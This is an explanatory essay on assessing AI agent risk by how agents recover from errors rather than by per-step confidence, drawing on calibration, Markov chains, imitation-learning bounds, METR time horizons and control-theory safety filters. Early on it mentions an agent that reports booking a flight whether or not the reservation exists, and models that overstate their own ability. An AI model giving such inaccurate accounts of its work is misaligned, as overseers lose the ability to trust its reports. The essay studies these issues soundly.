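# Judging AI agent risk by recovery from errors rather than by confidence at each step

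## Errors, confidence and recovery in AI agents

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes actions to reach a goal, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. The agent may search the web, run a command, edit a spreadsheet or send a message. It then uses the result to choose its next action. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the agent declares the task finished or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of steps allowed in the run.

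*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and describes each run as a loop. The run begins with a goal g and a first observation o₀. At step t, the agent reasons, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot or a tool's reply. The agent's policy, π, assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, given g and everything that has happened so far. The full record of actions and observations is the trajectory, which other authors call a trace or a transcript. Because the agent's past is part of the input to every decision, a mistake at step 4 can mislead the agent at step 5, which is also its first chance to notice the mistake.

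The model operates within a harness, the software that runs the tools, passes the results back and may retry a failed call. What the model writes can differ from what has happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Errors, failures and harm

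*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never cause a failure because they never reach the outside of the system.

Duan and colleagues apply this definition to agents. In one of their examples, an agent searching for a flight clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at the next step types "SEA" into it. One step later it recognises the problem, and three steps after that it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search. The error left the run in a wrong state for several steps and used up some of the agent's budget, but it did not end the search.

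Task failure and lasting harm are different outcomes, and either can occur without the other. An agent that runs out of steps while looking for a hotel has failed but harmed nobody. If an agent frees disk space as requested but deletes the only copy of someone's photographs in the process, it has completed its task and done harm. Avižienis and colleagues likewise define safety separately from continuity of service, as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

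Lasting harm is much of what sets agents apart from chatbots. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a reader who spots a chatbot's wrong answer can discard it and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas an agent's wrong action persists. An early action that nobody can undo also limits the corrections the agent can make later, so the harm extends to the rest of the run.

### Where step confidence comes from

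Many methods for predicting problems give each action a step confidence, a numerical estimate of how likely that action is to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to produce this estimate. The usual ones draw on three sources.

The easiest way to measure an agent's confidence is to have the model write a probability next to each action, which takes one more line of output and no access to the model's internals. These probabilities tend to be high, round numbers, and the training that makes models pleasant to use can make them more overconfident. Experience during a task does not reliably correct this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimate their ability to solve tasks and continue to do so as they work through a task with many steps.

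A language model also computes a probability for every token, the small unit of text in which it writes, and combining these gives a score for the whole action. This method requires access to the probabilities. The score also depends on wording as well as meaning, because the model divides probability between answers such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" even though they mean the same thing.

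One can also estimate confidence by having the model choose several times and counting how often it makes the same choice. If eight samples out of ten pick the same file, the confidence is 0.8. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and it is often unclear what counts as agreement between actions. Two differently worded database queries may return the same rows, and the same call may return something else after the environment has changed.

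Whatever its source, a confidence score is open-loop, because it applies to one output alone at the moment of choice. A closed-loop judgement is made after the agent has had the chance to continue, see what its action did and respond.

Researchers evaluate confidence scores in two main ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 steps and about 90 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

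Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without showing which steps to check. If 80% of all steps succeed, for example, giving every step a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but does not rank the steps by risk. AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a random failure has a higher risk score than a random success, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Suppose three successful runs have risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two failed runs have 0.3 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, the failure has the higher score in all except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would change their calibration but not the AUROC.

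What counts as being right matters for either measure. A run's reliability is the probability, from its present point, that the task will succeed. A confidence score can be well calibrated for single steps but badly calibrated for reliability, and multiplying the step confidences together does not generally give a well-calibrated estimate of reliability.

### Four things that pass for recovery

People who call an agent's mistake recoverable may mean any of four things. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

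Self-recovery is recovery through the agent's own later actions. Duan and colleagues include the agent's built-in retrying and reflection, and they do not require the agent to mention the error. An agent that gets stuck switching between two product pages and then buys the right product has recovered, even if it never diagnosed the loop.

In recovery with outside help, a person takes over or a monitor inserts a hint. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction between fault tolerance, which a system manages by itself, and maintenance, which involves an external agent. They add that the distinction depends on the boundary of the system, so repair also counts as fault tolerance if the system includes the repairman. A recovery figure for an AI agent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the supervising software was part of the system under test.

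An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects, which depends on both the action and its surroundings. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five classes. R0 actions change nothing. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and after an R2 action it can compensate at a known and bounded cost. R3 actions need a human, an outside process or unlimited effort to put right, and R4 actions cannot be undone. Because the scale partly reflects who does the undoing, only R4 is irreversible in the sense used here. Exact restoration is demanding because someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. A cancellation notice sent after a mistaken message, an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026), therefore compensates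 for the message without reversing it.

An action's name is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them with the browser's restore function. Text in a plain input box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of them. Undoing an action can also do damage. When a second person had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. These small tests on artificial files and forms are enough to show that undo does not always work, but not to estimate how often it fails.

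Rollback by the harness is the last of the four, and the easiest to mistake for a guarantee. A harness can save checkpoints and return to one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides the state of a run into the agent's context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, and the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. Rollback cannot recover the tokens and time already used. For example, the rewind function in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not restore files changed through shell commands, or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that rollback of outside effects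 such as payments was rarer still.

In ordinary cases, some of the four can be present without the others. An agent that sends a contract to the wrong client may notice, send it to the right one and finish the task, but it has still disclosed the contract to the wrong client. An agent that renames the wrong folder has made an error that anyone could reverse in a second, but the error stays if the agent never looks at the folder again.

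### Recoverability belongs to an agent, a state and a budget

Recoverability, the quantity that matters most for what follows, is the probability that a given agent, in a given state after an error and with the budget it has left, gets back to a state from which the task can succeed without lasting harm. All three conditions are needed. No table of actions can supply this number, however carefully someone has labelled the actions as reversible or irreversible. (Control theory has a relative of the idea, the recoverable set, which contains the states from which some sequence of actions still avoids failure, whether or not a particular agent would find it.)

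The chance of recovery depends on the agent, as data from Duan and colleagues show. On tasks in which three models all made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The comparison is imperfect because each model was recovering from its own errors, and some models' errors may have been harder to recover from. Still, a single recovery rate for "computer-use errors" would have been wrong for at least two of the three.

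Whether an agent can still complete its task after an error depends partly on how many steps it has left. If it needs six steps to get back from a wrong path and ten more to finish, it can succeed with twenty steps left but not with twelve, even though the agent, the state and the action are the same. Lin and colleagues saw something like this when they ran two mid-sized models on ALFWorld, a simulated household with a budget of 50 steps. They measured progress by the number of steps an expert planner still needed to reach the goal. After the first error, that number returned to its earlier value in about six episodes out of ten, but the agent completed the task in at most one in ten. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder episodes probably contribute too, because they produce both more errors and more failures. Each model's stated confidence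 in the action that was its first mistake averaged more than 0.84.

### The risk of a single step

These distinctions allow a simple split of the risk that a step carries:

expected loss = chance of an error × chance that the error stays unrepaired × loss if it does

If an agent's confidence in a step is calibrated, it gives the probability of an error, but not the probability that the error goes unrepaired or the size of the resulting loss. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that it is about to delete the right data. No backup exists, so a mistake could not be repaired, and it would cause a loss of 10,000 units. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1 × 10,000 = 100 units. Another agent is only 60% confident that it is opening the right file. It repairs 95% of such errors by closing the file and opening another, and an unrepaired error causes a loss of 100 units. Its expected loss is 0.40 × 0.05 ×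 100 = 2 units. The deletion is fifty times as risky, but a monitor that stopped agents below 90% confidence would allow it and stop the other agent from opening the file.

Part of that contrast comes from the size of the loss, but repair also matters when the loss is the same. Two steps might each have a confidence of 90% and a loss of 100. If the agent repairs 95% of its errors at one step and none at the other, the expected losses are 0.5 and 10. Lin and colleagues similarly use a wrongly opened file and an email to the wrong recipient to illustrate that two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how easily the agent can recover.

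The split also shows that overconfidence does the most damage when an error won't be repaired. If the agent that is 99% sure about the deletion is actually right 95% of the time, the expected loss rises from 100 to 500. If the agent that is 60% sure of its file is right only half the time, the expected loss rises from 2 to 2.5.

The formula is a simplification because it assigns no loss to a repaired error, even though repairs use up steps. If each repair adds a loss of 5, opening the file has an expected loss of 3.9 instead of 2, and near the end of a step budget a repair can leave too few steps to finish the task. The second factor is also much harder to estimate than the first, since it depends on what the agent would do next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) partly follows this approach. It treats the model's stated confidence as one of several inputs to an estimate of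 error, then weights errors by their consequences, so a message to the wrong recipient can count for more than a plain task failure.

Even a capable model may not do this weighing by itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could often state their uncertainty accurately but then acted as if mistakes hardly mattered, even under severe penalties. The second and third factors therefore probably have to come from outside the model's own report. Step confidence can overstate the risk where agents routinely repair their mistakes and understate it where one confident action cannot be undone. The remaining questions are when each of these happens in practice, how large the distortion is, and what an evaluator or a monitor could measure instead.

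## Why confidence at each step does not add up to the risk of the task

Anyone who has a confidence score for every step of a run will be tempted to multiply the scores together. If an agent is 95% likely to be right at one step and 95% likely at the next, and the steps are independent, it is right at both about 90% of the time. For n steps with confidences c₁ to cₙ, this gives the product rule:

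estimated reliability = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Under this rule, any error is final. The product is the chance that every step is right, so an agent that opens the wrong page and goes back counts as a failure, even if it then finishes the task.

### Fifty steps, with and without repair

By the product rule, an agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong would have a 0.95⁵⁰ = 8% chance of completing a 50-step task. But if the agent repairs 90% of its errors at once, and only the remaining errors ruin the task, then each step has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 probability of ruining the task, and the agent succeeds 0.995⁵⁰ = 78% of the time.

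A careful agent gets only 1% of its steps wrong but never repairs an error, so it completes a 50-step task 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. The product rule is exact for this agent because every error is final. Under the same rule, the other agent would succeed only 8% of the time, so someone who used the rule to choose between them would pick the careful agent, even though it is the worse one.

Better calibration would not help, since the scores of 95% and 99% are already correct. They leave out the repair rate, and the chance of success depends heavily on it. If the error-prone agent repaired 70% of its errors, it would succeed only 47% of the time. If it repaired 80%, it would match the careful agent, because both would then ruin the task at 1% of their steps.

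The example favors the error-prone agent by assuming that repairs take no extra steps. That agent makes about 2.5 errors in 50 steps. If each repair took four extra steps, it would need about nine more steps than the careful agent and might not finish within a strict limit of 50.

### Calibrated steps can give a wrong total

The product rule can also fail when agents never repair anything. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps and needs both to succeed. One toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes, so that both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The product is 1/4, but the agent succeeds whenever the coin lands heads, so its true reliability is 1/2.

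If step one instead succeeds when a coin toss lands heads and step two succeeds when the same toss lands tails, a confidence of 1/2 is still perfectly calibrated at each step, and the product of the two confidences is still 1/4. But the steps never succeed together, so the true reliability of the task is 0.

The difference comes from the correlation between the steps, ρ. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

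P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example the last term is ρ/4, which brings the total to 1/2 when ρ = 1 and to 0 when ρ = −1. The product rule's error is more limited when each step usually succeeds. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the product is 0.81 and the true joint probability is between 0.80 and 0.90. Over many steps the error can be much larger. If each of 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure is final, the product rule gives a reliability of 8%. The true reliability can be as high as 95%, if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, or as low as 0, if every run contains at least one failure.

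For agents, correlation between steps is more likely to be positive, because a misreading of the task or an early mistake can spoil many later steps. Failures then cluster in the same runs, and the product of the true step accuracies underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues also show why correlation matters more in long tasks. Its effect at a given step is proportional to √((1 − R)/R), where R is the chance that every earlier step succeeded. This factor is 1/3 when R is 0.9 and 3 when R is 0.1, so the same correlation has nine times the effect at the lower value of R.

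Overconfidence pushes the estimate the other way. If an agent reports 99% at every step but is right 95% of the time, multiplying its reports over 50 steps gives 61%, whereas multiplying its real accuracies gives 8%. Lin and colleagues put the two effects into one identity:

product of reported confidences − true reliability = effect of overconfidence − effect of dependence

The effects of overconfidence and dependence between steps can cancel out, so a product of step scores that matches the observed success rate is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. But the effects can differ in size. In one set of chained questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence raised the product by about 0.47 and dependence offset only about 0.05 of that. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the effect of dependence reached 0.13 by step 20.

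When errors are final, the chance of completing a task is exactly the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. One minus that conditional probability is the step's hazard, the chance of failing there after getting through every earlier step. Estimating the hazard late in a task takes a lot of data, because only runs that have not yet failed contribute. With a constant hazard of 5%, only about 77 of 1,000 runs get through 50 steps.

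### Asking whether the run can still succeed

All of this depends on what counts as a successful step. The usual label records whether the step achieved its local goal, such as opening the right file. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative they call the survival convention, which labels a step 1 if the run so far (the prefix) can still lead to success and 0 if it cannot.

This label allows for repair, so a wrong click that the agent can undo gets a 1. Deleting the only copy of a file that the task requires gets a 0. Once the label reaches 0 it stays there, and every step of a successful run gets a 1, so the product of the labels always equals the outcome of the run. In the version of the coin example where the steps never succeed together, no run can succeed, so the label is 0 from the first step and a confidence of 1/2 at that step is no longer calibrated.

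The confidence at each step still has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If both steps succeed only when the same coin flip lands heads, a run that passes step one is certain to pass step two. The probability that both succeed is therefore 1/2 × 1, and multiplying 1/2 by 1/2 would repeat the original mistake.

An evaluator cannot determine this label from the step alone, because whether a run can still succeed depends on everything that might happen later. The evaluator could copy the state of the run and let the agent continue from it twenty times. One success would prove that the label was 1, but twenty failures would not prove that it was 0, since the agent may have missed a way to recover. The label also ignores how likely success is. A prefix gets a 1 whether one continuation in a thousand succeeds or nearly all do. The label is therefore similar to the recoverable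 set in control theory, whereas measuring recoverability as a probability requires a model of what this particular agent does next.

### Recovery as a Markov chain

The simplest such model is a Markov chain, in which a run moves between a few states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. Let a run be in one of four states: Working, Error, Success or Failure. Success and Failure are absorbing, meaning that a run which enters them stays there. At each step the other two states have these probabilities:

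| Present state | To Working | To Error | To Success | To Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Error | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |

Write r_W for the chance of eventual success from Working and r_E for the same chance from Error. Each equals the chance of succeeding at the next step plus the chance of moving to another state and succeeding from there:

r_W = 0.02 + 0.93 r_W + 0.05 r_E

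r_E = 0.45 r_W + 0.50 r_E

The equation for Error simplifies to r_E = 0.9 r_W. Substituting this into the equation for Working gives 0.025 r_W = 0.02, so r_W = 0.80 and r_E = 0.72. An error therefore reduces this agent's chance of completing the task by only a tenth of its value, from 0.80 while working to 0.72 just after the error.

For any number of states, the same calculation is r = (I − Q)⁻¹ b, where I is the identity matrix, Q holds the probabilities of moving among the non-absorbing states, and b holds the probability of succeeding at the next step from each of them. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the average numbers of steps that a run spends in each state. A run that starts in Working spends an average of 40 steps there and 4 in Error.

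If the two probabilities for what happens after an error are swapped, an agent in Error returns to Working with probability 0.05 and fails with probability 0.45. The row for Working is unchanged, so the agent still makes an error at 5% of its working steps, and a calibrated step confidence would still be 95%. But its reliability falls to 0.31 while working and 0.03 just after an error.

Counting errors would be misleading here. The agent that recovers well averages two errors per run, and the agent that recovers badly averages about 0.8, because most of its runs end soon after the first error. Anyone who chose the agent with fewer errors per run would pick the one that fails in more than two-thirds of its runs over the one that fails in a fifth.

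The chain also separates recoverability from reliability. In the original version, an agent in Error gets back to Working 90% of the time, which is its recoverability if the budget is unlimited. From there it completes the task 80% of the time, so the reliability is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

A step budget lowers all of these numbers. With 50 steps left, the original agent succeeds 55% of the time from Working and 48% from Error. With 10 steps left, the figures are 17% and 12%. An error removes a tenth of the agent's chance of success when steps are unlimited, and about a quarter near the end of the budget.

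Real agents fit this model only roughly. Their past stays in their context, so an agent that has misread an instruction may keep making the same error, and its chance of repair is lower the third time than the first. One can handle this by adding states, such as separate ones for noticed and unnoticed errors. But each new state adds probabilities, and the only way to estimate them is to observe what agents do after they go wrong.

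### What one mistake costs a learner

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, ran into the same problem years before language-model agents existed. The standard method, behaviour cloning, trains on recordings of the expert. The learner may copy the expert well in situations the recordings cover, but a single mistake can put it in a situation the expert never got into.

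Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the learner's total loss on a task can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Here T is the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the situations that the expert visits. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil. With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra loss can be as high as 25 out of a possible 50.

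Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this bound and point out that some problems show quadratic growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item. When it relies on its own previous output instead, the formula gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 predictions, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent.

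Ross and colleagues then show what changes if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the two disagree, which happens with average probability ε, and each disagreement adds at most u.

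If u is 2, the learner in the 50-step example has an extra cost of at most 1. If a single mistake can spoil the whole task, u can be as large as 50 and the bound returns to 25. So the quadratic growth comes from mistakes that keep adding cost at later steps, which is also the conclusion from the Markov chain.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to get a low error rate in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The training data therefore includes examples of what to do after the learner's own mistakes.

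The constant u assumes that the *expert* recovers from the error, so it doesn't measure the learner's ability to recover. A driving program might have a small u because a good driver could always steer back to the road, yet drive into the ditch every time because it has never learned to steer back. ε reflects the program's own weakness, so it has to be measured in situations that the program itself creates. Because u is also a worst case, one irreversible action can make it large even if the learner would almost never take that action.

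Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call essentially the same quantity the recoverability parameter. Their main result, however, is that ordinary behaviour cloning can do much better than the old bound if it trains with the logarithmic loss. This loss, the usual one for language models, penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, the upper bound on reward lost relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, even where a mistake can lose a lot of reward. If the total reward has a fixed range, the bound does not depend on the length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the expert.

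This result weakens the idea that errors must compound in long tasks. We learn little about recovery from it, because the guarantee works by limiting the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in the run. The guarantee also requires that the set of policies under consideration include the expert's own. If the set-up changes slightly, so that the expert acts randomly and rewards accrue at every step, the quadratic growth returns and is unavoidable without something like a recoverability condition.

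Robots have a further difficulty, because their actions are continuous and a learner can never match a steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic learner can have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. In outline, the learner faces two possible systems that it cannot tell apart from its data. An action rule that keeps one of them steady makes the other unstable, so small errors can grow whichever rule the learner picks.

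In a simulation of a system that recovers if left alone, learned policies did better at first than random actions or no action, but worse in the end because they prevented the recovery. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Language-model agents mostly choose among discrete tokens, for which errors compound at most polynomially, so the finding that errors can compound exponentially does not carry over to them directly. It does show that an agent's own corrections can prevent recovery even in a forgiving environment.

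### Does a constant error rate doom long tasks?

A popular argument applies the product rule to AI in general. If a model errs with probability e at each step, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so long tasks are out of reach. The online essay *agent economics a botec on feasibility* gives a typical version, in which an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

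The algebra is correct if e is the rate of unrepaired errors. The argument goes wrong when people use the rate of *all* errors instead, or treat e as a fixed property of language models. An agent that errs at 5% of steps and repairs nothing has about an even chance of getting through 14 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it has the same chance of getting through 138. Success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly.

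Evidence on e comes mainly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted a constant hazard, or a fixed chance of failing for each minute a human would need. The time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. One rationale for the constant-hazard model, given in Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task consists of a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt.

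The argument for doom has been a poor forecast. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) measured a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hazard rate, a model would complete a task of that length only about 15% of the time. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

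Under the constant-hazard model, those two horizons correspond to a chance of failure per human minute of about 1.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.5% for GPT-5. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired none of its errors, GPT-5 could have reached its horizon either by making 36% as many errors and repairing none, or by making just as many and repairing 64% of them.

### What success curves can show about recovery

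Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, written in February 2026, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in survival analysis. If h is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The difference matters most for tasks far from the horizon:

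| Task length | Success if hazard is constant | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

Figures for a single model also fit this pattern. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's results that GPT-5's horizon falls from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success to 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon would be 44 minutes under a constant hazard and 21 minutes with k = 0.6. This is a rough check because both of METR's figures come from a fitted curve.

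A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining hazard even if agents never recover from errors, so the decline alone does not show that agents that got through the first hour had learned to fix their mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours, the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes, and every error is final. Average success is then 55% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, the one-hour figure would imply only 9% success on four-hour tasks, so the hazard appears to decline.

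Real tasks do differ this much. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore a poor guide to what happens inside a typical run. For many tasks, whether the model can do the task at all seems to matter more than whether it happens to make a mistake.

The horizontal axis is also a problem because it shows how long tasks take humans. METR stresses that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. So the "hazard in the thirtieth minute" comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from observing agents in their thirtieth minute of work.

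Each extra minute of human time also does not add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It is hard to see how a fixed risk per human minute could produce this pattern.

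The general rise in horizons is more certain than their exact values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The uncertainty is greatest for high-reliability horizons, which people need to know when delegating work that must not go wrong. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the curve METR uses, and the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

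It is also unclear how far the curves apply to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies, and finds that at 80% success the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether they were completed successfully. A score on them does not necessarily reflect lasting harm done along the way.

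A success curve can still provide some evidence about recovery if reviewers also count the errors in the runs. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take it 1,000 steps, and reviewers find errors in 2% of its steps, or 20 per run. If every error made the run fail and errors were independent, the agent would succeed about twice in a billion runs. To succeed half the time with a constant chance of failure at each step, it must get past about 97% of its errors, either because it repairs them or because they never mattered. The success curve alone would look the same for an agent that made fewer than one error per run.

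## Control theory: finding the states from which recovery is possible

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer cars, aircraft and robots, worked on recoverability long before language agents existed. They consider a state safe only if the system can still avoid failure from there. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) say the fundamental problem of the field is that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. Their example is a self-driving car approaching stopped traffic at high speed.

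### A car that has not crashed yet

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), has no room to swerve, and can slow down by at most 6 metres per second every second. At speed v and braking rate a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 900/12 = 75 metres. If the queue of traffic is 60 metres away, then even if the car brakes fully now, it will hit the queue nearly three seconds later at about 13 metres per second. Yet a check of its present state would show that it has hit nothing and has 60 metres of clear road ahead.

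Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, set out the usual way to make this exact. The failure set contains every state that the system must never enter. A margin function l(x) measures how far state x is from failure, and it is negative inside the failure set. The safety value function then looks at the whole future:

V(x) = max over action sequences of [ min over future times τ of l(x(τ)) ]

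To compute it, one takes the best available sequence of actions, finds the moment when it comes closest to failure, and records the margin at that moment. If V(x) is zero or more, a way to avoid failure exists. If it is negative, none does. For a car at distance d from the queue, V is d − v²/(2a):

| Distance to the queue | Margin now | V with full braking | V for a driver who brakes half as hard |
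|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 200 m | 125 m | 50 m |
| 100 m | 100 m | 25 m | −50 m |
| 60 m | 60 m | −15 m | −90 m |

The states where V is at least zero form the recoverable set, which Wang and colleagues call the maximal safe set. Whether a state belongs to this set depends on the car's speed as well as its position. At 15 metres per second, the car needs only 19 metres to stop, so 60 metres is more than enough.

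The last column shows that recovery may be possible even when a particular driver can't achieve it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a recoverable set for each policy: the starting states from which that policy avoids failure for a time T and ends in a region already known to be safe. At 100 metres, the car is in the recoverable set of the driver who brakes hard but not of the one who brakes gently. This definition is close to recoverability, with T as the budget, but it gives a yes or no answer because the car's motion is deterministic.

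### Reaching the goal as well as avoiding failure

A parked car never crashes, and an agent that sends no emails never sends one to the wrong client. Recovery also requires that the task can still succeed. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem: the system must reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. Let ℓ_F be the margin to failure, and let ℓ_T be a function that is zero or more only inside the target. The value of a state s is then

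V(s) = max over policies and times t of min{ ℓ_T(s_t), min over τ ≤ t of ℓ_F(s_τ) }

This is zero or more only if some policy reaches the target without failing first. For an agent with a step budget, t ranges only up to the number of steps left.

The value also satisfies an equation that links each state to the next, which makes it possible to learn from experience. If s′ is the state after action a,

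V(s) = min{ ℓ_F(s), max{ ℓ_T(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The inner part represents whether the system has arrived or can move to a state from which it can still arrive. The outer minimum makes the value negative in any failed state, so no later gain can compensate for a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large enough gain could compensate for one.

### How a safety filter works

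A safety filter applies this test to every action before it takes effect. Kim and colleagues review several designs, of which the simplest is model predictive shielding. At each update, the filter does four things:

1. It takes the action that the main controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state that this action would produce by the next update.
3. From that predicted state, it simulates a fallback policy, such as full braking, and tests whether the fallback reaches a known safe state without a failure.
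4. It allows the action if the fallback works, and otherwise runs the fallback at once.

Suppose the car is 100 metres from the queue and its cruise control issues a command to hold 30 metres per second for another half second. The car would then be 85 metres away and could still stop, so the filter allows the command. The same command at 85 metres would bring the car to 70 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The filter brakes instead, and the car stops 10 metres short of the queue. A filter that tested only whether the next state was a collision would have let the car continue at full speed until it was 10 metres away.

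The guarantee follows by induction. Every action that the filter allows leads to a state from which the fallback works, so the fallback is available again at the next update. Bajcsy and Fisac prove a general version in which the main controller can propose any action, as long as the first state passes the test and people behave within the limits that the designers assumed. The proof does not depend on the controller's confidence, so a badly overconfident controller is as safe behind a correct filter as a calibrated one, although the filter will probably have to interrupt it more often.

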